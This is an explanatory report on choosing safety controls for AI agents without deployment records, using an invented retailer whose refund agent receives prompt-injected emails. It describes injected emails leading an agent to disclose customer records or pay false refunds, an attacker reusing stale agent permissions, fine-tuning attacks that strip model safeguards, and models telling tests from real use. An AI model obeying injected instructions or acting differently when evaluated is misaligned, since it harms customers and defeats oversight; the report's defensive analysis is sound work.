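# How organisations choose safety and security controls for AI systems that have no deployment track record

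## What a track record shows and why new AI systems lack one

An organisation that uses an AI system has to choose safeguards to prevent harm, detect it when it happens and limit the damage. With older technology, it can look at how often similar systems failed, how much damage they did and which safeguards seemed to help. With a new kind of AI system, it has to choose with very little of this evidence. The problem is most serious for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, databases or code. An agent's mistakes may be actions, such as making a wrong payment or deleting a file.

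In security, a control is a safeguard that makes a harm less likely, detects it, or limits its damage. O'Reilly's *Protecting Data and the Places Where Data Resides* gives the examples of a firewall, which prevents harm, an intrusion detection system, which detects it, and a changed firewall rule, which corrects the weakness afterwards. Recovery also includes undoing damage, such as restoring a deleted file. Detection reduces losses only if someone acts on the alarm in time.

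The effectiveness of a control is the share of a given loss that it removes in the setting where the organisation uses it, or 1 − (loss with the control ÷ loss without it). Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place. A track record is recorded experience of a system or control in real use, long and varied enough to support an estimate, so a demonstration or a first two weeks without incident does not qualify.

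### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical retailer runs an agent that reads 10,000 customer emails a week, looks up customer records and issues refunds. Ten of those emails a week, or 520 a year, contain a prompt injection. These are instructions hidden in material an AI system reads so that it will follow them as if they came from its operator. Without controls, all 520 would succeed. The expected annual loss is the expected number of harmful events that year multiplied by their average cost.

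| Harm | Events a year | Average cost | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent discloses customer records | 20 | £20,000 | £400,000 |
| Agent pays a false refund | 500 | £200 | £100,000 |
| Total | 520 | | £500,000 |

The retailer is considering four controls:

- An input filter scans each incoming email and holds back those that seem to contain instructions to the agent.
- Tighter permissions narrow the records the agent can open and the actions it can take.
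- Human approval of refunds puts an employee's check before each payment.
- Logging with rollback keeps a record of what the agent does and lets staff reverse the actions that are reversible.

Staff may be able to recover a false refund, but they can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. Rollback therefore does little about the disclosure, which is the larger loss.

This is why effectiveness has to refer to a given loss. A control that removes half the refund loss and none of the disclosure loss is 50% effective against false refunds, 0% against disclosures and 10% against the two together, and it leaves an expected annual loss of £450,000. A supplier could truthfully advertise it as "50% effective", but that figure would apply only to false refunds, which account for a fifth of the total loss.

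A real retailer would not have this table, because it wouldn't know how many hostile emails to expect, how many would work, or how much any of the four controls would reduce the total. The missing information would come from two records, one of how often and how badly the AI system fails and one of how much each control helps.

### The record of the system

Insurers notice the absence of the first record most directly, because they need data on the frequency and severity of losses to set prices. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* reports that generative AI has almost no loss history for underwriters to model, and that insurers have responded by excluding it from liability policies. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026, describes the same shortage of claims data for losses that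 AI causes. Sasha Romanosky, who studies cybersecurity and insurance at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters that the industry was still discovering what security controls it needs to contain autonomous models.

Some history is accumulating, but little of it involves organisations that only deploy AI. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which these organisations barely appear.

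Public incident databases are bigger, but they don't show failure rates. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often use causes harm. If the retailer logged twice as many bad refunds this year as last, the agent might have got worse, the volume of email might have doubled, or someone might have started checking. Separating these factors requires data on use, which for most kinds of AI harm either doesn't exist or isn't public.

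Their own case study shows how misleading raw incident counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases for 2024 and twelve matching entries for 2025, with the 2025 entries covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Six of those entries describe individual people. Nearly all of the estimated total comes from the other six, which are reports of safety tests and composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Taken at face value, the counts would mean that the harm had grown at least five-thousandfold in a year.

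Compulsory reporting would help, but few laws require it. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting laws only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. The two American laws apply to a handful of frontier developers. The EU law covers "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it does not require authorities to pool or publish the reports they receive. A retailer's refund agent would most likely fall outside all three laws.

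Many organisations would lack the information to fill in a report. In a survey cited in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, only 21% of executives claimed complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. Tests before launch don't substitute for experience either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, performance on such tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

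### The record of the control

A control's record is harder to build than a system's because it requires comparing losses with and without the control under otherwise similar conditions. That comparison takes time. The retailer's twenty disclosures a year average five a quarter, and a control that halved them would lower the expected count to 2.5. But if disclosures occur independently of one another, about one in eight quarters would have two or fewer even without the control. A single good quarter after installing the control would therefore be weak evidence that it works.

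Ordinary computer security has records of this kind, but their findings can be inconsistent. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) brings together 18 field studies that link controls at real organisations to real attacks or losses. One of the controls is multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from an app. Researchers studying Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But when Marsh, an insurance broker, compared organisations with and without each of eleven controls, multi-factor authentication ranked last. Organisations that had hardened their systems (closed off features attackers could use) were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim, compared with 1.44 times for those using multi-factor authentication.

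Both findings could be right. Organisations may turn on multi-factor authentication for some accounts and forget others, and Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. There are also reasons to doubt each finding. Microsoft was assessing its own product, and Marsh tested the controls one at a time, so differences between the organisations could have distorted its results. Either way, nobody can take a single figure for the effectiveness of multi-factor authentication and apply it to a new setting.

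Even less evidence exists for AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at IBM lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards were working. Many organisations rely on published frameworks, which are sets of requirements or recommended practices, and assume that compliance brings protection. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes this assumption as not fully tested.

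In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, acknowledged to Help Net Security that no large long-term study yet compares incident rates between organisations using technically specific frameworks and those relying on broader governance. Specific frameworks, such as AIUC-1, set out technical controls for agents, while broader ones, such as the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework, deal with things like risk committees and documentation. Koyejo called the field "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". His admission is more believable because evidence in favour of specific frameworks would have suited him. His lab contributed to a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, and he co-founded Virtue AI, a company that has published a case study of structured AI security controls.

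He did support them with an analogy to multi-factor authentication, a specific, auditable control that reduced breaches where policy commitments had not. The analogy is weaker than it first seems, given where that control ranked in Marsh's comparison.

No study of the kind Koyejo described seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026) uses the AI Incident Database (1,365 records in the full snapshot), but it measures compliance with regulation as its outcome, so it cannot show whether organisations using one framework have fewer incidents than those using another.

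The nearest thing to a comparison of incident rates predates his remark. Teleport (2026), a company that sells identity and access software, commissioned interviews with 205 infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% reported an incident, against 17% of those that limited access to the task at hand. But the incidents were self-reported at one point in time, Teleport sells the remedy, and the survey compares permissions, not frameworks. The organisations that give AI wide access may also be the ones that use it most. Black Hat MEA's *The governance gap* describes a survey of 687 IT and security leaders by Jamf, another software vendor, in which incidents rose with the depth of AI deployment. It is reasonable to treat the Teleport figures as weak evidence for tighter permissions, but it would be a mistake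 to enter them in the retailer's table.

### Why older records transfer poorly

A team with no track record of its own will naturally use one from last year's system or from another company, but several things make this difficult.

Developers replace AI models within months, and a supplier can change the model under the retailer's agent without the retailer doing anything. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* lists new data, shifting user behaviour and changes in connected software as other reasons a finding that held at launch may stop being true. Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the data company Databricks, told Help Net Security that existing controls assume static assets. Developers' own figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show that the success rate of prompt injection fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, though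 it stayed relatively high. A retailer relying on tests of an early model from that period would probably have overestimated its risk with a later one. If the supplier swaps the model after three months, the old model's record will contain about five disclosures, and someone will have to judge whether they help predict how the new model will behave.

Unlike physical hazards such as rust, attackers also adapt to new controls. People who write hostile emails, for example, respond to a new filter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers consistently develop new successful attacks against the best current models, and one crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks. An input filter may have a good record only because nobody was seriously trying to beat it. The problem is older than AI. The review in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* excludes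 studies from before 2017 because threats such as ransomware had changed so much that the findings might no longer apply.

A control's value also depends on where it is used. A filter with a given miss rate matters much less in front of an agent that drafts replies for an employee to send than in front of one that can pay out money. An employee who approves twenty refunds a day may read each one, but probably won't at two thousand a day. People who oversee AI systems also tend to trust the output too much, which is known as automation bias. "Human approval" can therefore mean very different things in practice. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* draws a contrast with vaccines, which manufacturers produce consistently and doctors give in known doses, so a measured effectiveness refers to one definite thing.

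Finally, some controls are themselves AI models. The retailer's input filter could well be one. It would then have its own failure rate, supplier and updates, and an attacker could target it directly. Replacing either the agent's model or the filter's would put the pair's track record in doubt. Replacing a model also puts in doubt the record of any safeguards trained into it. Koyejo's lab found that attacks that retrain a model on new examples got past Claude Haiku's safeguards in 72% of cases and GPT-4o's in 57%. A team running a successor to either model can't assume that those percentages still hold.

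Some past experience applies better to new systems. In the 2024 review, the most effective controls were patching software promptly and reducing what attackers can reach, both of which have been used for decades. The retailer's closest equivalent is tighter permissions. If the surrounding software gives the agent no way to open other customers' records, the agent can't disclose them, whichever model runs it and whatever the email says. How much of the £400,000 this removes depends on how narrowly the retailer can set the permissions while still letting the agent do its job.

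## How teams choose controls now

Developers of AI agents already have to decide how far to restrict them, knowing that each restriction can make an agent less useful. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 such developers at IBM for what is probably the most detailed account so far of how people make this choice. The developers came from different product teams, built agents for customer support, IT, banking and other work, and all had some experience of dealing with risks in those agents.

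### What the researchers asked

Each developer first filled in a questionnaire. They described their product and picked the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight that included privacy, reliability and fairness. They then rated how relevant the risks under those principles were to their product. The researchers took the risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a published catalogue.

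In the interview of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks by importance and explained the order. The five were drawn at random from the risks that developer had rated relevant. The developers' reasons are more useful than their rankings, which can't be combined into a general ranking of agent risks because different people ranked different sets. The draw may also have left out a developer's biggest worry.

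The last exercise was a bow-tie analysis, a diagram that comes from older safety-critical industries. The developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and put it in the middle. On the left went its causes, with the preventive controls that act on them. On the right went its consequences, with the protective controls that limit them. If the retailer did this for the disclosure of customer records, part of the diagram might look like this:

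- **Left side.** A hostile email tells the agent to send out another customer's details. The preventive controls are the input filter and tighter permissions.
- **Right side.** A stranger now has a customer's address. The only protective control is logging, which lets staff find out whose address it was and warn that customer.

The right side is nearly empty because nothing on the retailer's list can get the address back, which is a reason to put more effort into the left side.

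Developers in this study ranked risks but not controls. The interview plan had no step for comparing two controls for the same risk and explaining a preference, so readers have to infer how developers chose controls from the bow-tie discussions and what they said about obstacles.

### Why some risks ranked higher

Developers mostly judged a risk by what it would do to their product. Fourteen talked about the quality of the agent's work, 13 about whether users would adopt it, 12 about failures in live use and 11 about regulation. Nine mentioned business objectives, including clients' concerns. The counts show how many people raised each subject in an open conversation, so the difference between 14 and 11 means little.

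Teams often have business reasons to make an agent safe. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, said mistakes were not tolerable because they could cost users heavily. But teams have less business reason to spend time on harms that fall on outsiders or will only matter to the business later. Another developer gave low priority to the risk of someone exploiting users' trust in the agent because it was "much longer along the road map". Only three of the 35 picked the principle that covers social and environmental wellbeing, so hardly anyone had the chance to rank a risk such as job losses.

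Developers gave risks lower priority when they were confident in the technology. Fourteen considered how robust the agent's model, tools and other components were. One of them worried less about the agent misusing its tools because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". That confidence may not apply to the next model.

Teams could rank a risk higher when they didn't fully understand how to mitigate it, and they tended to rank it lower when the fix was straightforward. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data high because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways and nobody fully understands how to stop it.

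I think the natural explanation is that the ranking records how worried a developer still is.

Some developers see a risk as nearly solved if a fix is readily available, and as unresolved if there is none. Only nine developers discussed difficulty, so this is not a general rule.

A ranking of risks does not settle the order in which a team adds controls. The retailer could rank disclosure first because it has no complete defence against prompt injection, but spend the month setting up refund approval because it knows how to do that. Risks ranked lower because they are easy to fix can still cause harm until someone installs the fix.

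### What held mitigation back

The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 developers raised. Controls take work to build and more work to maintain, for example when new kinds of prompt injection appear. Twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance, and one of them said that the more you limit an agent's tools, the less valuable it is. Ten said that mitigation competed with business priorities, nine mentioned time pressure and six mentioned the cost of running extra checks.

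Fifteen described limited or unclear ownership. One team had to look for workarounds for a vulnerability in a tool it depended on, because the team that had built the tool did not consider the vulnerability a priority. Another developer, who said "I'm the tech guy", regarded regulation as someone else's concern.

At the retailer, these pressures would favour the input filter over tighter permissions, regardless of which would prevent more disclosures. The agent's team could buy a filter and put it in front of the agent without asking anyone. Tightening permissions would require help from whoever runs the customer database, and might stop the agent from doing some of its useful work.

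### What developers used and what they lacked

The developers described a wide range of controls, including these:

| Control | Developers (of 35) | Closest match at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, preset responses or limits on output | 15 | None |
| Checks on whether the agent did its task correctly, often by another model | 14 | None |
| Filters on what enters and leaves the agent | 11 | Input filter |
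| Access control over data and tools | 9 | Tighter permissions |
| Limits on the agent's tools, in some cases with reversible actions | 8 | Tighter permissions, rollback |
| A person who confirms or revises the agent's actions | 7 | Human approval |

The table shows how often developers made agents safer by limiting their autonomy. One team, for example, ended up with a predefined workflow instead of a fully adaptable system. The table is a poor guide to how popular each control is, because each developer analysed only one risk. A developer who chose the risk of an agent repeating the same action had little reason to mention access control.

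Thirteen developers said that mature controls did not exist yet, and ten struggled to assess the risks. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Another could not get enough test examples specific to a client's business.

Seventeen developers worried that the controls, many of which run on AI models, were inconsistent. One described adding such a control as "introducing another point of failure". Rules written into an agent's instructions have a similar weakness, because the agent may not follow them. Six developers acknowledged that their controls reduced a risk without removing it, and one called their disclaimer "a crappy solution".

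These gaps help to explain why effort has so much influence on which controls teams choose. A team can estimate how many weeks a control will take to build, but it often has no way to estimate how much harm the control will prevent, so effort may be the only basis it has for comparing two controls.

### How far the findings apply outside IBM

All 35 developers were describing their own work, and all worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board and governance software. Lee and colleagues also recruited people who had already dealt with agent risks, so the participants were probably more careful than average. The three people who coded the transcripts worked for IBM at the time, although authors from outside the company helped develop the themes.

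Developers who use AI coding assistants also seem to improvise. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes participants who had no formal guidance and invented their own controls. They restricted the agent's permissions, wrote configuration files to constrain it, reviewed changes one at a time and asked the AI about remaining security problems. The paper calls these strategies effective where participants used them, but recommends evaluating them before they become standard practice. Less experienced participants often had no strategy.

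*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines products, so it offers a partial check on self-reports. Of 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026, 16 had settings for the agent's scope, 15 had approval steps while the agent was running, and 14 had a way to specify policies. None used intent anchoring (roughly, holding the agent to what the user asked for) or trust labelling (marking how far the agent should trust a piece of data), although academics had studied these two the most. The three common controls all depend on people, who may tire of approving requests or leave the scope so wide that the setting gives no protection.

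### The October 2026 survey

There is some evidence that customers leave agents' permissions open. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% of whom agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Guardrails (instructions and constraints built into the AI itself), outside containment and human oversight were among the most common. Yet 69% said that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

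*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Illumio published the survey as its own research. Neither article names another sponsor or an outside polling firm. Illumio sells software that divides networks into isolated segments, so it benefits if companies decide they need firmer limits on what agents can reach.

The mismatch between belief and practice is also weaker than it looks. Someone who believes in limiting access could have chosen outside containment, which may itself limit access. The least-chosen control may also have been close to the others. If everyone named two controls, the shares add up to 200%, so a lowest share of 25% means there were at most eight options. With six options, the average share would have been only 33%.

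Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice president of industry strategy, told Help Net Security that organisations put off restricting a new agent because it is hard to define what the agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in this argument, but twelve of the IBM developers described much the same trade-off.

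Respondents also sounded more confident when answering general questions than specific ones. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers a different survey, in which 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents' access to what the task required. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-security company Rubrik supported, found that 95% of organisations had targets for recovery time and 30% had robust, fully tested rollback.

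Illumio and Rubrik both have a commercial interest in finding gaps, but their sponsorship explains less of the contrast between two answers from the same group of respondents. A retailer that lists "logging with rollback" as a control should therefore be able to say when it last reversed a refund as a test.

### How to recognise a list ordered by convenience

Cost is a reasonable factor in choosing controls, and a cheap control may deserve to come first. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat intelligence and security research at Cisco, makes the related point in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* that a company still in the early stages of adopting language models doesn't need agent tracing. The problem arises when teams start with the easiest controls without asking what each one would prevent.

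Suppose the retailer's list starts with logging and rollback, followed by human approval of refunds, the input filter and, "once we understand the agent better", tighter permissions. The first two deal almost entirely with false refunds. Even if they eliminated that loss, about £400,000 of the £500,000 would remain. Someone without the retailer's figures could still notice several warning signs:

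- The list names controls but not the harm each one should reduce. "Human approval" looks like protection for the whole system until someone writes "false refunds" beside it.
- Controls that need another team's cooperation are at the bottom or missing, and no named person has the job of getting that cooperation.
- Every control near the top leaves the agent with the same access and powers as before.
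- The difficult controls have no date, and no condition that would trigger them.
- The order matches a compliance framework that the organisation already used for other software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that organisations without a security strategy for agents often fall back on existing frameworks.
- The team can produce a policy but no test results. In IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, which covers 113 security chiefs, 66% had a dedicated AI policy and 71% had not tested their AI security.

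Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. A reviewer can learn more by asking the team to reorder the list as if every control cost the same and needed no outside approval. If tighter permissions moved from fourth place to first, the team had originally ordered the list by convenience. The retailer might still have good reasons to keep that order, but it would need to explain why it was addressing the larger loss last.

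## Starting from a baseline of controls

A baseline is a set of controls that specialists expect every system of a given kind to have. A team that adopts the baseline before ranking other controls is less likely to order its list by convenience. It can then use its judgement on decisions that go beyond the baseline, such as whether to buy an input filter or which refunds an employee should approve.

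One reason to start from a baseline before ranking controls is that some controls only work if others are already in place. For example, if a retailer uses an AI agent to issue refunds, staff can't reverse a refund that nobody logged, and the retailer can't narrow the agent's permissions if the agent shares a login with other programs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "foundational control" for identity, logging and other infrastructure that the remaining controls depend on. A team can see that these come early without knowing any failure rates.

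The other reason is that much of an AI system is ordinary software. NIST, the US standards body, predicts in its slides for the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) that the controls for cybersecurity risks to AI will be largely similar to those for other software. If so, an organisation can begin with controls it already understands.

### How NIST adapts its baseline to AI

NIST publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls called SP 800-53. A companion document lists the baseline controls from that catalogue for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular use. It can add controls, fill in details that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, or explain what a control means for that use.

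An annotated outline (NIST, 2026) shows how NIST staff are building overlays for AI. They take known attacks on AI systems and find the catalogue controls that address each one. They assume the organisation already has the moderate baseline, note which of these controls are in that baseline, and then tailor the controls to a use case. The outline covers predictive AI and uses two examples, forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants.

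Control AC-06, least privilege, illustrates this process. It means giving each user or program only the access it needs for its job. The control is already in the moderate baseline, and the overlay doesn't change its requirement, but NIST adds a discussion of how to apply it to AI. NIST says least privilege should cover "non-human identities", including AI agents, as well as people. Organisations should consider giving each training process, model service and monitoring agent its own identity, and should limit service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects the necessary access to change over the system's life.

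At the retailer, the catalogue control might have led someone to check what each customer-service employee can open. The overlay would prompt the same check for the agent's account. The retailer would still have to decide whether the agent needs to see payment details or old addresses to answer an email.

The outline covers eleven controls, and NIST does not change the requirement itself in any of them. Six are additions to the moderate baseline, such as a control to prevent attackers from extracting data. Vulnerability scanning is already in the baseline, and NIST specifies that it should happen at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that the organisation sets. This timing would matter to a retailer whose supplier can replace the agent's model.

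No finished overlay exists for the retailer to use. NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027, covering agents last. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on it.

That update renamed NIST's project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The planned use cases look the same under the new labels. NIST has not altered its older documents, so anyone searching for the overlays will find both names.

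A retailer that can't wait can look at other baselines. The Center for Internet Security's *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments* introduces three guides that extend a widely used set of security controls to language models, agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Two security companies, Astrix Security and Cequence Security, helped develop the guides.

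### Other ways to order controls

IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* compares three ways to organise controls: by function, by stage of the system's life, and by threat. The choice affects which gaps a team is likely to notice.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, starts from threats. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into its environment, AI platform, model and data, and lists the SP 800-53 controls that address each threat in each part. The retailer's larger loss would fall under "sensitive information disclosure", for which least privilege is listed in all four parts. *SAFE-AI* also gives the residual risk for each threat, which in this case is that a team may miss some of the ways information can leak because AI systems are complex.

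A team that starts from threats is more likely to say which harm each control should reduce. But Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect, and their entries don't include estimates of how likely each threat is or how much of it a control would remove. A team with time for only five controls would still have to work out which five to choose.

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a baseline of controls for every AI system, then adds controls for the design, development, deployment and operation phases. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* explains how the researchers ordered the controls within each phase. They took threats from two published lists and calculated a weighted sum to see which controls could reduce risk the most.

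This method's weakness is that it seems to count the threats a control addresses without measuring how much it reduces each one. For example, RAND links one control, restricting a model's interface to authorised users, to five named threats. A control that slightly reduced five threats could outrank one that nearly eliminated a single threat, such as the disclosure of customer records. RAND offers its ranking only as a starting point and acknowledges that an organisation's own risks may differ.

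NIST's second project, the Cyber AI Profile, organises its advice by function. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's existing list of security outcomes to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Each outcome in the draft has a proposed priority from 1 to 3 (Farmer and Abutouq, *Cyber AI Profiles*). NIST held three public working sessions in August and September 2025 to identify these priorities, so the priorities reflect what participants thought important at least as much as any evidence of effect.

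Reviewers wanted to know more about how NIST had set the priorities. In April 2026, NIST presented four options for changing them:

- keep the three levels and define them better
- add a fourth level for activities to address first
- replace the priorities with a measure of how far the AI-specific considerations differ from traditional cybersecurity
- remove the priorities and keep the explanations

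The third option would change what the ratings mean. In NIST's sample tables, managing identities and credentials for AI systems is rated priority 1 under the existing scheme and "Minimal" under the measure of difference. Both ratings could be right, because giving an agent its own login may be routine work for a security team and also one of the first things the team should do.

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each failure but decline to prescribe any. They argue that the right choice depends too much on the use, because the same failure may be tolerable in one deployment and serious in another. They also identify who can apply the controls, which depends on whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge.

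The last case may be closer to the retailer's than it looks. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' own agents are starting to use customer-facing services. If a customer's agent writes to the retailer's agent, the retailer can't control the customer's agent and can only limit how its own agent responds. Reid and colleagues' refusal to prescribe is reasonable for failures that arise between agents, but it gives an inexperienced team little help with its first decision. They don't reject minimum standards, though, and refer readers to existing guidance for the risks of single agents.

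### Matching controls to the stage of adoption

Amy Chang's point that a company new to language models doesn't need agent tracing applies to other controls too. A retailer with one agent gains nothing from controls on how agents delegate work to each other. Engineering effort was the most common obstacle for the IBM developers, and building controls for a system the company doesn't have would waste it. NIST's plan fits this argument because it has separate use cases for assistants, single agents and groups of agents.

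A company can move to a later stage without deciding to. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers adding agents to everyday office software, which gives non-technical staff access to them by default. A company could believe it was still trying out a chatbot when some employees already had agents that could read their email.

An organisation's inexperience with AI is also a poor reason to put fewer controls on a powerful system. NIST's overlays are meant for organisations that already have a security programme, so a company without one has more to do before it gives an agent access to customer records. It is safer to define the stage by what the system can do, so that an agent that pays refunds gets the same controls whether or not the company is new to AI.

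### Agreement is not measurement

A baseline shows what experts agree on, which can include controls whose effect nobody has measured. NIST describes overlays as an opportunity to "build consensus" and develop a starting set of controls with broad support. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* gives a reason for every control but no measured effect, and some of the reasons don't apply to every system. For example, one reason is that training users to follow good practice helps reduce prompt injection. That may be true where employees paste material into a chatbot, but the retailer's injections arrive in emails from strangers.

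A control does not become better supported each time another framework includes it. For example, SAFE-AI and NIST's overlay both include least privilege, but both take it from SP 800-53. The 2024 review of field studies is better evidence for least privilege, though its findings came from ordinary computer systems.

Organisations can also end up treating a baseline as a checklist. The retailer could mark least privilege as done because its agent has its own account and a written list of permissions, even if those permissions cover every customer's record. Its entry would look the same as one from a company that had restricted the account properly.

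Defenders of baselines can reply that baselines prevent known omissions with little effort. A reviewer does not need to know attack rates to find that an agent has no log or that six people share its password. If the organisation already logs its other software, logging the agent too should take little extra work.

This reply is convincing when the list of controls is short and the organisation already has most of them. It is less convincing for a company starting from nothing, or for an unordered list of 100 controls, where the team could still do the most convenient ones first.

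Teams can shorten a baseline by removing what doesn't apply to them. RAND's baseline includes cameras and biometric entry systems for the buildings that house the computers. A retailer that rents its model would leave these to the supplier but should confirm that the supplier has them. Kressel and colleagues note that the customer and the provider of a hosted AI service often share responsibility for a control, and someone has to establish who does which part.

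### The five-country rule

Once a baseline is in place, a team needs a way to choose further controls before anyone has measured how well they work. In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a rule for this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

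Resilience means the service keeps working, or stops safely, when something goes wrong. An action is reversible if staff can undo it. Containment limits how far damage from one failure can spread, for example by keeping the agent away from records it doesn't need.

An organisation can apply the rule without knowing much about how often an agent fails, because containment and reversal mainly reduce the cost of each failure. If N is the expected number of failures a year, a control that lowers their average cost from C to C′ cuts the expected annual loss from N × C to N × C′. The share removed is 1 − C′/C, which does not depend on N. If the retailer's staff could recover £100 of every £200 false refund, they would halve the refund loss whether there were 5 false refunds a year or 500.

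An input filter reduces N, so its value depends on what share of hostile emails it stops, which can change as attackers adapt. Testing beforehand may not establish that share either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. By contrast, checking an account's permissions usually shows which records it can open.

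The retailer would still need some idea of N to know whether a control was worth its cost. Recovering £100 per refund saves £500 a year if there are 5 false refunds and £50,000 if there are 500. This is easier to judge for disclosures, because preventing one would save £20,000 on average. The rule is therefore most useful for harms that are rare, expensive and hard to undo.

Staff can reverse a false refund only if they notice it, and containment fails if the software enforcing it has a flaw. Limiting the size of each refund does little against an attacker who keeps asking for small ones, so the retailer would also need to limit the total.

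### Applying the rule to the retailer's agent

The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The retailer doesn't know the likelihoods, but it can start with impact and reversibility.

| Action | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question about delivery | Customer gets wrong information | Usually, by sending a correction | Let the agent act alone |
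| Open the sender's own record | Disclosure, if an impostor sent the email | No | Check identity first and show only the details needed |
| Open another customer's record | Disclosure, at an average cost of £20,000 | No | Remove the access |
| Pay a refund | False refund, at an average cost of £200 | Often, if they notice in time | Hold payments for a day, cap the daily total and require approval for large amounts |

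This puts tighter permissions first among the four candidate controls, followed by human approval and rollback for refunds. The input filter comes last because it does nothing to limit or reverse the damage from an email that gets past it. This provisional order is almost the reverse of the convenient list. The agencies still recommend filters as one of several layers of defence against prompt injection, and describe strong input controls as a partial mitigation.

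In one invented scenario from the agencies' guidance, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts up. An attacker who compromises a connected scheduling tool uses those old permissions to reach customer accounts, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer's software should therefore check permissions at every request. The agencies also advise against letting agents write to their own logs, which matters here because staff would rely on the log to find and reverse false refunds.

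These controls would burden customers and staff. A customer who wrote from a new email address would have to prove their identity or wait for an employee, and every refund would take a day longer. The agencies accept that safety will reduce efficiency somewhat, but they don't explain how much efficiency an organisation should give up. If the retailer applied the rule strictly enough, its agent would save no work.

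The retailer may not need to weigh these costs, because the same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that opens customer records and pays refunds hardly fits that description. On a strict reading, the retailer should start the agent on general questions about delivery and returns, and add records and refunds later, if at all. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping low-value tasks. If many customers were writing to ask where their parcel was, the retailer might do better to put a tracking link in the confirmation email.

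## Judging a control before it has been used

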